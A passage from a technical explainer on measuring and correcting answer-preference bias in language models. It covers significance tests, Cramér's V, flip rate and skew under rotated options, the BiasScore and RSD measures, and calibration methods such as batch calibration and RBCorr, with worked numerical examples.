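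The chi-square test accounts for the number of answers through its degrees of freedom, but its p-values become unreliable when expected counts are low. A common rule of thumb is at least five expected predictions per answer. With 23 answers and 150 questions, the expected count is 6.5 per answer. BEAR's 14 one-to-one relations each have 60 questions and 60 answers, so the expected count is only one.

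Simulation works better in these cases. A researcher can generate thousands of sets of uniform guesses, calculate χ² or the TVD for each, and see how often the simulated value is at least as large as the model's. To account for the model's knowledge, the simulation can answer each question correctly with probability equal to the model's accuracy, and otherwise choose evenly among the wrong answers.

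Testing many relations creates false alarms. If a model had no bias in any of BEAR's 60 relations and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, three relations would look biased on average, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/60 = 0.00083. For a relation with 23 answers, this raises the critical χ² value from 33.9 to about 49. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the relations it flags. Testing three templates separately would mean 180 tests.

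### Significance and the size of the bias

χ² grows with the number of questions, so a small probability doesn't mean that the bias is large. If Llama-30B had given the same shares of letters on only 100 questions, χ² would be 7.6 instead of 75.8, just below the value needed for significance at the 5% level.

*Cramér's V* removes most of this dependence:

V = √( χ² / (N(k − 1)) )

Cramér's V is zero when a model's predictions are spread evenly across the answers and one when they all go to a single answer. It is 0.159 for Llama-30B, with either 100 or 1,000 questions, and 0.109 for GPT-3.5-turbo. With two answers, V is twice the total variation distance (TVD) from the uniform distribution, so a V of 0.17 means a split of about 58.5% to 41.5%.

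The rubric experiment shows why both χ² and V are useful. GPT-OSS-120B's χ² of 25.2 on the news summaries is statistically significant if all 16,000 judgments are independent, but V is only 0.02 and the TVD can't be more than 0.02. A bias that small would rarely matter for the average score. Gemma-3-27B had a much stronger bias, with V averaging 0.114 over the datasets on a five-point scale and 0.220 on a nine-point scale.

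V is only approximately independent of sample size, though Xu and colleagues describe it as unaffected. In small samples, uneven answer counts that arise by chance raise V, as they do the TVD. An unbiased guesser would have a V of about 0.13 with 50 four-option questions and about 0.03 with 1,000, so comparing V between small tests of different sizes can be misleading.

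## Reordered options: separating preference from accuracy

Ploner and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's answers about continents were close to uniform, although the model strongly favoured Europe when a generic phrase replaced the place name. A model that favours some answers can therefore still have a flat predicted-answer distribution because it knows the subjects. Comparing models of different accuracy by their distance from uniform is risky, because more accurate models will tend to look less biased.

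### A model that knows some answers and guesses the rest

Suppose that a model knows a share *a* of the answers in a balanced set with k possible answers, and that the questions it knows are spread evenly over those answers. For every other question, it ignores the subject and draws an answer at random from a fixed preference P. The known questions add a/k to each answer's share of the predictions, and the guesses add (1 − a)P:

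predicted-answer distribution = a/k + (1 − a)P

Subtracting the uniform share 1/k from both sides leaves (1 − a)(P − 1/k) on the right. Every deviation from uniform is the deviation in P multiplied by 1 − a, so

measured TVD = (1 − a) × TVD of P from uniform

The share *a* is lower than the accuracy because some guesses are right. The guessed questions are balanced too, so a guess is right 1/k of the time whatever P is. Accuracy is then a + (1 − a)/k, and rearranging gives

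1 − a = (1 − accuracy) × k/(k − 1)

Educational testing uses an equivalent adjustment called "negative marking". *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes this rule as giving one point for a right answer, deducting 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one and giving zero for a skipped question, so that guessing scores zero on average. If a model skips no questions, its average score under this rule is exactly *a*.

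The table applies the formula to the continent accuracies under the assumption that all three models have equally strong preferences, with a TVD of 0.5. With a preference this strong, "Europe" might make up two thirds of a model's guesses and each other continent one fifteenth.

| Model | Accuracy | Share guessed (1 − a) | Measured TVD if P has a TVD of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
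| GPT-2 | 0.62 | 0.456 | 0.228 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The same preference looks 27 times as strong in RoBERTa-base as in Mistral. With 150 places, a TVD of 0.012 comes to about two predictions. (These values apply to counts of top answers, not to average softmax shares.)

Dividing a measured TVD by 1 − a gives an estimate of the preference behind the guesses. In the MMLU experiment with 250 correct answers per letter, Llama-30B had a TVD of 0.119 and GPT-3.5-turbo had a TVD of 0.079. If their accuracy on those questions matched their accuracy on the full test, they guessed on about 63% and 44% of the questions, and their preferences had TVDs of about 0.19 and 0.18. The two models would then have about equally strong preferences when they guess, though for different letters, and GPT-3.5-turbo's measured TVD would be lower mainly because it guesses less often. The division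 also magnifies noise, and it is useless for Mistral, where the estimate would rest on about three errors.

### Flip rate and skew

Option letters allow a more direct test, because researchers can move the options and see whether the model's choice moves with them. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* asks every question once for each rotation of its options, so each option appears exactly once beside each letter. PriDe uses the same orders.

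The researchers identified the model's choice by its text, not its letter, and computed two measures that don't require an answer key. The *flip rate* is the share of questions for which the chosen text changes between rotations. The *skew* is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers, counting only those questions.

One question, for example, asks which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered A in all four rotations. In the original order, A is "heat", so an ordinary test would count the answer as correct. In the other three, A is "electrical", "solar" and "light", so the question counts as a flip.

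The proof that connects these quantities to the overall letter counts is short. If a question doesn't flip, the model chooses the same option in every rotation, and that option visits each letter once. The question's answers are then spread evenly over the letters, whether the option is right or wrong. Let F be the flip rate and g the distribution of letters among the answers to questions that flip. Pooling all the answers gives

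share of answers at each letter = (1 − F)/k + F × g

Subtracting 1/k from both sides gives

deviation from uniform = F × (g − 1/k)

Multiplying every deviation by F also multiplies their standard deviation by F. Therefore

standard deviation of all letter shares = flip rate × skew

The TVD factors in the same way, and the chi-square divergence from uniform scales with F². The Kullback–Leibler divergence has only an upper bound, which is F times its value for g.

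Two imaginary models with four options show how different behaviour can produce the same counts:

| | Flips rarely, strong lean | Flips often, mild lean |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 60% |
| Share of A among answers to flipping questions | 55% | 35% |
| Skew | 0.173 | 0.058 |
| Share of A among all answers | 31% | 31% |
| Standard deviation of all letter shares | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| TVD from uniform | 0.06 | 0.06 |

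(The other three letters share the rest equally.) A real example is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Their overall standard deviations are nearly the same, but one has a higher flip rate and the other has a greater skew.

The equation has the same form as the model of knowing and guessing, with F in place of 1 − a and g in place of P. If a model guessed at random from P, the two equations would nearly coincide, since a guess would land on the same text in all four rotations at most once in 64 questions. But the flip-rate equation holds by arithmetic, without any assumption about what the model knows, as long as every option appears equally often at every letter. When the researchers instead drew four orders at random for each question, the standard deviation typically differed from the product by about 16%.

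### Results for open and closed models

The main experiment covers 41 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from seven families that include Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. The 12 tests have two, four or ten options per question and include school science, law-style reasoning and a 535-question part of MMLU. Some models were not run on every test, which leaves 446 model-test combinations.

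Across these combinations, accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.95 with the flip rate and only −0.33 with the skew. More accurate models change their answers much less often, but accuracy is only weakly related to how strongly the changing answers favour certain letters. Comparing models by overall letter counts therefore partly ranks them by accuracy.

Some of the link between flips and accuracy is unavoidable, because a question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its k answers. The flip rate therefore can't exceed k × (1 − accuracy). With four options, this limit has no effect at accuracies of 75% or less, and the correlation there is still −0.88. Uncertainty may also contribute to the link, since questions tended to flip when the two most probable letters in the original order had similar probabilities, even among questions that the model got wrong in every rotation.

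When the researchers estimated each model's letter preference with PriDe and divided it out, the skew fell by about 36% on average and the flip rate by only 2%. Dividing by the same preferences after shuffling them among the letters raised the skew by about 34%. These results are good evidence that the skew reflects a preference for particular letters or their places in the list.

The researchers also gave the MMLU questions to three closed models, with an instruction to reply with one letter. They asked the questions in their original order twice, because closed models can answer the same prompt differently each time:

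| | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate over four rotations | 3.6% | 34.2% | 11.6% |
| Skew | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| Standard deviation of all letter shares | 0.0007 | 0.0038 | 0.0030 |
| Answers that differ between two runs of one order | 1.7% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| Answers that differ between two orders | 1.6% | 21.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-6 Luna's letter counts are almost perfectly flat, yet its answers to a third of the questions changed at least once. The counts stay flat because the changes favour no letter, so high accuracy isn't needed to explain them. Most of the changes have little to do with order, since repeating the prompt changed 16.8% of the answers. Interpreting a flip rate for a model like this therefore requires a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt. Ku generated five responses to each law school admission question and recorded how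 often all five agreed, which provides suitable data for such a baseline.

### What corrections change

The researchers compared several corrections on tests with at least three options. PriDe and a version of batch calibration both divide out an estimated letter preference. Batch calibration estimates it from the model's average letter probabilities. For the "reversal product", the researchers asked each question with the options in one order and in reverse, multiplied each option's two probabilities and chose the option with the largest product.

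| Correction | Change in flip rate | Change in skew | Placement range | Ranking reversals | Change in accuracy | Change in stable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
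| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

The percentage changes are averages on a logarithmic scale. The *placement range* is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy, depending on which letter holds all the correct options. A *ranking reversal* is a pair of models whose order on a test depends on the rotation. A *stable wrong answer* is one that the model gives in every rotation.

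PriDe and the reversal product both cut the standard deviation of recalls, calculated over all rotations, from 0.064 to 0.036, but this number doesn't show how their effects differ. PriDe changes where the order-dependent answers fall, leaving just as many questions with such answers as before. The reversal product makes many of these answers consistent, which also makes model rankings more stable.

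The reversal product reduces the skew less because it averages letters in pairs. Reversing the order moves an option at A to D and an option at B to C. Averaging these pairs cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, but it leaves a preference for A and D over B and C unchanged and only partly removes a preference for A alone.

The model became consistent but wrong on about 39% of the questions whose answers stopped flipping under the reversal product. In nine out of ten of these new stable errors, the wrong option was the one the model had already chosen most often across the different orders.

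A flip rate also doesn't capture changes in confidence that leave the top answer the same. Guda and colleagues calculate the variance of each option's probability over all possible orders, then average it over the options. If a model gives an option a probability of 85.7% when it is listed as A and 72.7% when it is listed as B, the model's choice doesn't flip, but the variance is 0.004. A model that gave every option the same probability in every order would get a perfect score of zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so Guda and colleagues add a penalty for indecision when they train models to reduce this measure.

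### Partial knowledge

The model of knowing and guessing treats each answer as either known or unknown, so it leaves out partial knowledge. In the radiator example, Phi-3-mini gave "heat" probabilities of 44%, 44% and 32% in the three rotations where it wasn't at A. These are all above the 25% expected from chance, so Phi-3-mini had some relevant knowledge, but its preference for A outweighed that knowledge.

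Partial knowledge can make the formula give impossible results. Suppose a model can always rule out two of four options and then picks whichever remaining option comes first. It is right half the time and answers A 50% of the time, B 33%, C 17% and D never. The formula gives a = 1/3, so known questions alone would put 8.3% of all answers at D. Solving for P then gives D a share of −12.5%. A negative share in a large sample is a sign that the formula doesn't fit.

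*Check The Scoreboard* tests directly for partial knowledge by asking models to list the options they think are wrong. Models get credit for each wrong option they eliminate, but score zero if the list includes the right answer. Across 31 models, ranking by this score instead of accuracy changed the order more than a simple rewording of the prompt did. Accuracy alone therefore misses some differences in what models can rule out. But the score also depends on how willing a model is to eliminate options, and the Llama 3.1 models eliminated relatively few.

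### Errors that cancel and errors between similar answers

Rotating the options evens out a preference for particular letters because the same option can move from A to B. If a researcher turned the continent questions into a lettered quiz and rotated the options, any preference for the word "Europe" would remain, because the word is the same under any letter. Evidence of a preference for a factual answer therefore has to come from the model's errors.

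If all guesses come from one preference P, the chance of wrongly answering "Europe" should be (1 − a) times Europe's share of P, whichever other continent the place is in. Real errors can break this rule in ways that make the overall distribution misleading.

Errors can cancel completely. If a model called every Asian place African and every African place Asian, but got everything else right, each continent would still receive one sixth of the answers, so the TVD would be zero. Accuracy would be 66.7%, which under the formula corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers and guessing evenly on the rest. A model that actually did that would have a recall of 66.7% for every continent, whereas this one would have a recall of zero for Asia and Africa and 100% for the other four.

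Confusion between similar answers can have the opposite effect, tilting the totals without any general preference. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on a nearly balanced set of names from 99 nationalities. The best prompting method got 77.6% right, and the errors tended to stay within the correct region. Smaller networks trained for the task made more errors across regions and favoured nationalities with more training examples. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) reports that the most common confusions for two prompting methods were Tamil names labelled Indian, and English and Welsh names labelled British.

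Suppose that English, Welsh and British each account for 1/99 of the names, and a model labels half of the English and Welsh names British. If it makes no other errors, "British" gets twice its fair share. The model never gives this answer for a Japanese or Brazilian name, so the excess need not reflect a general preference for "British". Some of the errors may also be in the answer key, because an English person is British.

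One check is to merge similar answers after the test and recalculate the totals. This removes confusion within a merged group but keeps any preference that applies to all names. The reference distribution must also change, because a group of three nationalities should receive three times the share of a single one. Asking the model for the broader category directly is a different test. When Inoshita asked for one of 14 regions, accuracy was 75.1%, although converting the nationality answers to regions would have given at least 77.6%.

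Some errors depend on the individual subject. Wiland and colleagues examined mistakes by the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found no clear groups. The model placed the death of Kazım Ayvaz, a Turkish Olympic medallist who died in Sweden, in Turkey, which is a sensible guess. It also placed the Welsh mountain Elidir Fawr in the Massif Central in France, for no apparent reason. A model that always assumed people died where they were born would overpredict the countries that people in the test had left, so its bias would depend on which people the test included.

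### Uneven knowledge

The simple model also assumes that knowledge is spread evenly over the answers. If the model knows a different share of the questions for each answer, the prediction becomes

share of answer i = (share known for i)/k + (1 − average share known) × P(i)

Even with a uniform P, a model over-predicts an answer if it has learned a larger share of the facts for that answer than average. Suppose a relation has ten answers, and the model has learned 80% of the facts for one of them and 16% for each of the others. It has learned 22.4% on average and guesses evenly on the rest. The first answer gets 8% of all predictions from learned facts and 7.8% from guesses, or 15.8% in total instead of 10%. This is answer-frequency bias if the term means an uneven total, but it arises because the model is missing facts about the other nine answers.

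Recent models show gaps of this kind. *NaijaFacts* (2026) compares eight models on the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, average accuracy is about 30 points lower for Nigeria than for the other two countries.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy depends on the training text. They trained eight models with about 170 to 430 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tested them on BEAR-big, the larger version of BEAR. To estimate how often each fact occurred, they counted the sentences that mentioned both its subject and its answer, including by alternative names. Accuracy ranged from 14.8% to 19.3% across the models for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and from 77.3% to 83.8% for facts with 1,024 or more.

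The gap of about 60 points is large, but the overall accuracies imply that only about 1.4% of the facts are in the more frequent group. Most of the variation within BEAR-big is therefore among rarer facts. Christoph and colleagues modelled it with a curve in which the chance of a correct answer after x mentions is

1 − 0.92/(1 + x)^α

For the larger Llama-style model, α is 0.091, so the curve predicts 8% accuracy with no mentions, 26% with ten and 51% with 1,000. The curve is too low for the most common facts, since this model got 82.0% of the frequent group right.

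Part of the gap could come from preference. Frequent facts may often have popular answers, and a model that favours popular answers would guess those facts correctly more often. BEAR-big balances the answers within each relation, but not within each frequency group. Comparing frequent and rare facts with the same correct answer would remove this problem.

If a model's preference among continents is fixed, uneven knowledge affects how many errors it makes on each continent's places but not how those errors are divided among the wrong continents. The ratio of wrong "Europe" answers to wrong "Asia" answers should be the same for African places as for South American ones. A table of correct and predicted continents would show whether it is. With 150 places, RoBERTa-base would make about 83 errors, enough for a rough comparison, while Mistral's three would be far too few.

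## Classification labels: average probabilities, per-answer accuracy and correction

In a classification task, a model reads a text and picks a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Researchers can't rotate these labels among the answers as they can with option letters, because "positive" is right only for positive reviews. Many classification datasets are also unbalanced, so a plain tally of a model's answers has the same problem here as it does for LAMA's continent questions.

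In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz balanced the calculation instead of the dataset. They tested ten models on 279 tasks, including sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and multiple-choice questions. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B. The prompts contained up to 16 *demonstrations*, solved examples placed before the text to classify.

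### BiasScore and RSD

The first measure, *BiasScore*, uses the probabilities a model gives to the labels. For each correct label, take the texts that have it and average the model's probabilities over them. Then average the results, giving every correct label the same weight, and calculate the TVD from uniform:

balanced share of label y = (1/k) Σ (average probability of y over texts whose correct label is i)

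BiasScore = ½ Σ |balanced share of y − 1/k|

Suppose a dataset has 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones. The table shows the average probability that two imaginary models give to "positive":

| | On positive reviews | On negative reviews | Plain average | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a lean | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Model without a lean | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

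The plain averages are almost the same and mostly reflect the dataset. The balanced averages give a BiasScore of 0.10 for the first model and zero for the second.

This adjustment makes the estimate noisier, because the ten negative reviews carry half the weight. Reif and Schwartz calculated BiasScore from 32 examples per task, so a label that is correct for 10% of the texts would have about three examples. If a label doesn't occur in the sample, they leave it out of the average. A perfect model with ten labels would then give each of the other nine labels an average probability of 1/9, and its TVD from a uniform distribution over all ten would be 0.1.

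The second measure, *RSD*, is short for relative standard deviation. It depends only on the model's top answers:

RSD = √( (1/k) Σ (accuracy on label i − overall accuracy)² ) / overall accuracy

RSD resembles RStd, the spread of recalls that Zheng and colleagues used for option letters, but RSD also divides by accuracy, which is meant to make easy and hard tasks comparable. With two balanced labels, RSD equals the TVD of the top-answer counts from uniform, divided by accuracy. A model that gives the same label to every text in a balanced set of k labels has an RSD of √(k − 1), which is 1 for two labels and 1.73 for four.

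Unlike BiasScore, RSD does not fully remove the effect of an unbalanced dataset. With the 90 positive and 10 negative reviews, a model that always answers "positive" has an RSD of 0.71, and one that always answers "negative" has an RSD of 6.4. Both models ignore the text, but RSD divides by overall accuracy, which is much lower for the second. A few tasks like this could noticeably raise an average over 279 tasks.

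### Why the two measures disagree

Both measures showed substantial bias. With two demonstrations or fewer, the Llama 2 models had an average RSD of at least 0.6, and the base versions averaged around 0.9. Eight demonstrations reduced this considerably, and adding more made little difference. The averages below are for eight demonstrations. F1 is a performance score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing a label and using it wrongly.

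| Model | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.470 | 0.690 | 0.077 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.571 | 0.417 | 0.141 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.540 | 0.546 | 0.088 |
| Llama 2 13B, instruction-tuned | 0.592 | 0.397 | 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.601 | 0.432 | 0.064 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.607 | 0.389 | 0.085 |

Instruction tuning lowered RSD and raised BiasScore in all three pairs. Moving from 7B to 13B did the same for the base Llama 2 models, though the effect on BiasScore is small and goes slightly the other way for the tuned ones. (Llama 2's instruction tuning used a collection that overlaps with these tasks, which may have helped the tuned versions.)

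Two imaginary models with the labels "yes" and "no", tested on a balanced set, show how this can happen:

| | Hesitant model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" when "yes" is correct | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "yes" when "no" is correct | 0.52 | 0.05 for 70% of texts, 0.95 for 30% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| RSD | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| BiasScore | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The hesitant model gives "yes" only slightly more probability than "no", but it does so for every text, so it never answers "no". The confident model answers most questions correctly, and all of its errors are "yes" answers with high probability.

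Reif and Schwartz interpret their results similarly. The tuned models performed better and had a lower RSD, which means they improved on most labels, but their higher BiasScore means their average probabilities moved further from uniform. Reif and Schwartz conclude that tuned and larger models became more confident about some labels than others, whether by being more confidently right on the labels they are biased toward, more confidently wrong on the rest, or both. They therefore think a subtler bias remains.

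Part of the increase in BiasScore may come from sharper probabilities, which affect BiasScore because it uses soft aggregation. If the hesitant model's log-odds were ten times as large, its answers wouldn't change and its RSD would still be 1, but its BiasScore would rise from 0.05 to 0.33. Instruction tuning could have this effect without strengthening the preference for any label relative to the evidence. RSD also tends, by construction, to fall as accuracy rises. If the accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose by the same proportion as its F1, this alone would reduce its RSD from 0.69 to about 0.57, which is less than half of the actual drop.

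A further experiment fits the explanation based on confidence. Reif and Schwartz ran each task with five sets of eight demonstrations, then chose the set with the lowest BiasScore for each task. For the base Llama 2 7B, this gave a BiasScore of 0.024 but an RSD of 0.755, worse than the average of 0.690. For the tuned version, the same selection cut RSD from 0.417 to 0.250. When most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, averaging them is nearly the same as counting top answers, so the two measures should agree more for a confident model.

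BiasScore can therefore be low even when a small preference determines every answer. RSD can be low even when the probabilities show a preference, if that preference would only change answers on harder texts. Like RStd, RSD can also miss errors that all go to one of three or more labels, and it can be high just because some labels are harder to recognise.

### Correction as a test of the diagnosis

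Neither measure shows whether a model leans because it has a fixed preference for a label or because it can't tell the texts apart. One way to find out is to estimate the preference, remove it and see what happens to the accuracy. Researchers call this *calibration*, although the aim here is to remove a preference and not to match confidence to accuracy. The usual methods have the same basic form:

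corrected score of a label = log p(label | text) − estimated preference for the label

They differ mainly in the inputs they use for the estimate:

| Method | Inputs for the estimate |
|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Placeholders such as "N/A" and an empty string |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's own texts |
| Batch calibration | Real texts from the task, without their correct labels |
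| RBCorr | Real questions, with an equal number for each correct answer |

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed contextual calibration in 2021. It divides each label's probability by the average probability the label receives with the placeholders, which is equivalent to subtracting the logarithms. Fei and colleagues proposed domain-context calibration, which averages over 20 strings of random words, each about as long as a typical text. *Batch Calibration* uses no artificial inputs and instead subtracts each label's average score over the texts the model has to classify. About ten texts were enough for good results. On 13 tasks with one demonstration per label, Google's PaLM 2-S had an average accuracy of 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration, 65.0% with domain-context calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration.

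To see what the result of a correction can reveal, suppose a model classifies four reviews, two of them positive. The log-odds are the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", so the model answers "positive" when the log-odds are above zero.

| Log-odds | After subtracting the mean, 1.8 | Correct label, case 1 | Correct label, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.2 | positive | positive |
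| 2.4 | 0.6 | positive | negative |
| 1.2 | −0.6 | negative | negative |
| 0.6 | −1.2 | negative | positive |

Before the correction, the model answers "positive" every time in both cases, so the TVD is 0.5 and the accuracy is 50%. The correction reduces the TVD to zero in both cases. In case 1, it also raises the accuracy to 100%, because the model already ranked the reviews correctly and only a constant bias toward "positive" made some of its answers wrong. In case 2, the accuracy stays at 50%, because the model scored the positive reviews no higher on average than the negative ones. An even distribution after the correction is therefore not evidence that the model can distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

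*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* provides real examples of both cases. It tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on sentiment and safety classification, using 20 pairs of label words, including unrelated ones such as "circle" and "square". With eight demonstrations, 45 of the 86 model and label-pair combinations analysed had collapsed, meaning one label received at least 80% of the answers. Batch calibration restored balance in all 45 and accuracy in 36, while contextual calibration repaired only 16.

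The paper takes the restored balance in all 45 as the sign of a bias that doesn't depend on the text. That inference seems too strong. With two labels, some threshold will split almost any set of scores evenly, and the mean is often close to it, so batch calibration would tend to restore balance whatever caused the lean. The 36 recoveries in accuracy are much better evidence that a constant preference was hiding information the model had.

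In the 38 most severe cases, the placeholders used for contextual calibration always indicated the right direction of the lean but often underestimated its size. The correction never worked when the preference measured with placeholders was less than 55% of the average lean on real texts. Much of the bias in those cases appeared only when the prompt contained a real text.

Researchers can test other suspected causes in the same way. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models favour some labels because of their length in tokens, and proposes adjusting for length before calibrating. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* applied a version of this adjustment to 15 collapsed cases and repaired none, so length was probably not the main problem there.

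On the 279 tasks, Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration substantially increased bias on both measures for the tuned models. Domain-context calibration often helped, but mostly failed for tuned models with eight or more demonstrations. Their own method estimates the preference from the demonstrations. It removes one demonstration from the prompt, has the model classify it using the others, and repeats this for each one. It then averages the probabilities within each correct label before averaging across labels, as BiasScore does. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this reduced bias more than the other two methods, though a considerable RSD remained.

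They also trained models briefly on 16 examples per task. This lowered RSD and raised BiasScore, the same pattern as with instruction tuning.

### RBCorr on 12 models

Bhatt and Ivanova designed RBCorr for tests with known answers. They draw about 100 questions in which each option is correct equally often, and calculate the average log-probability of each option. They then subtract each option's average from its score on the remaining questions. Larger calibration sets, of up to 1,000 questions, added little.

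They tested 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on ten balanced sets of questions with two, three or four options. On the datasets they plotted, the correction reduced the lean of every model and raised or maintained its accuracy. The smaller Gemma and Llama models gained most. These are some of the detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy | TVD before | Change in TVD |
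|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (reading comprehension, yes/no) | 59.0% | +28.9 points | 0.410 | −0.401 |
| Arithmetic, yes/no | 74.2% | +12.4 points | 0.203 | −0.194 |
| EWoK (everyday situations, yes/no) | 65.9% | +6.6 points | 0.305 | −0.287 |
| MMLU science and technology, four options | 52.1% | +0.2 points | 0.146 | −0.108 |
| MMLU humanities, four options | 52.5% | −0.7 points | 0.125 | −0.061 |
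| MMLU social sciences, four options | 69.7% | −0.3 points | 0.038 | +0.040 |

The bAbI result is the clearest case of hidden knowledge. With two options, a TVD of 0.410 means the model gave one answer 91% of the time. Its error rate was 41.0%, exactly the minimum possible with that imbalance, so the model was right practically every time it gave the rarer answer. Correction raised its accuracy to 87.9%, slightly above the instruction-tuned version's uncorrected 86.6%. The base model could evidently tell most of the true statements from the false ones, but its bias toward one answer kept this ability from showing in its uncorrected accuracy.

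On EWoK, the original errors looked almost as one-sided, with a TVD of 0.305 and an error rate of 34.1%. The correction removed nearly all of the lean but raised accuracy by only 6.6 points. With two options, subtracting a constant can only change answers in one direction, from the overused answer to the other. This makes it possible to work out roughly how many changes helped:

| | Share of answers changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
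|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 40% | 35% | 6% |
| EWoK | 29% | 18% | 11% |

(The shares are rounded.) The model was therefore much less capable on the EWoK questions than on the bAbI ones, although this was hard to see from its errors before the correction. A model with a strong lean towards one answer makes many errors of one kind, but the lean alone doesn't show how many of them a correction can fix.

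On the MMLU science questions, the correction removed most of the model's preference for certain options but hardly changed accuracy. The preference probably affected mainly questions on which the model had little idea of the answer, so the correction replaced some wrong guesses with others. It may also have fixed about as many answers as it spoiled. In either case, the preference was real but did not keep the score down. Bhatt and Ivanova argue that such a correction is still useful because it rules out this preference as the explanation for a low score.

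RBCorr can increase a lean that was small to begin with. In the social science result, the TVD doubled from 0.038 to 0.078. RBCorr equalises the labels' average log-probabilities, which does not guarantee that each label is the top answer equally often. A few questions on which the model is extremely confident can shift an average without changing many answers.

Accuracy can also rise while the lean remains, so a gain in accuracy is by itself poor evidence that a correction has removed a bias. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contextual calibration raised the same model's accuracy by 11.7 points but reduced its TVD by only 0.029, from 0.333 to 0.304. RBCorr reduced the TVD by 0.222 but raised accuracy by only 5.4 points.

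### Corrections for one setting rarely work in another

If a preference were a property of the model, an estimate from one test should work on another. Bhatt and Ivanova checked this by estimating the correction in one setting and applying it in a second that differed in only the dataset, the model or the prompt. Both settings used the same model family and type of question. They counted a transfer as successful if the transferred correction achieved at least 80% of both the TVD reduction and the accuracy gain from a correction estimated in the second setting.

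| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful transfers | Average change in TVD over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.93% | −0.025 |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.42% | +0.030 |
| Prompt | 624 | 10.42% | +0.014 |

The criterion is strict, and it is unreliable where the original correction barely raises accuracy, because 80% of a tiny gain is mostly noise. The averages in the last column don't depend on the criterion, but they are also discouraging. A correction taken from another model or prompt left the answers slightly more uneven on average than no correction.

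Earlier work found preferences that change direction between tests. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 models from four families on two sets of yes/no questions. Without demonstrations, all four families leaned towards "yes" on questions about the properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Three of the four leaned towards "no" on questions about everyday situations. The MPT family switched from "yes" to "no" on the property questions when the prompt included an instruction and two demonstrations.

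They also compared two corrections. One used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with no question, and the other used the average scores on questions from the same dataset. The first overshot in three of four settings, and in one of them it turned the average lean into an opposite lean about as large as the original. The second removed between 91% and 106% of the average lean, where 100% would be perfect.

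The order of the demonstrations can also affect which label a model favors. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Llama 3 answered "ancient" 98% of the time when eight demonstrations alternated between the labels "ancient" and "modern". When the prompt grouped the demonstrations by label, all five models answered "modern" at least 83% of the time. The two labels were equally common in both prompts.

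A measured bias therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and dataset. "Llama-3.1-8B has a TVD of 0.41" is incomplete without them. Anyone who changes the dataset, label words, template or order of the demonstrations should measure the bias again.

### Correcting towards uniform when the labels are not balanced

All of these corrections aim, directly or indirectly, at an even distribution of answers. This is the right target for a balanced test, but on unbalanced data it can make an unbiased model's answers worse.

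Suppose a dataset has 10 positive texts and 90 negative ones, and a model classifies all of them correctly. Its log-odds for "positive" are 3 for every positive text, −1 for half of the negative texts and −5 for the other half. The mean over the whole dataset is

(10 × 3 + 45 × (−1) + 45 × (−5)) / 100 = −2.4

Batch calibration subtracts this mean, which moves the threshold from 0 to −2.4. The 45 negative texts with log-odds of −1 are now above the threshold, so accuracy falls from 100% to 55%. The method has treated the true rarity of positive texts as a bias against "positive". A balanced calibration set avoids this. The average log-odds are 3 for positive texts and −3 for negative ones, so the balanced mean is zero and the correction changes nothing. However, building such a set requires knowing the correct labels.

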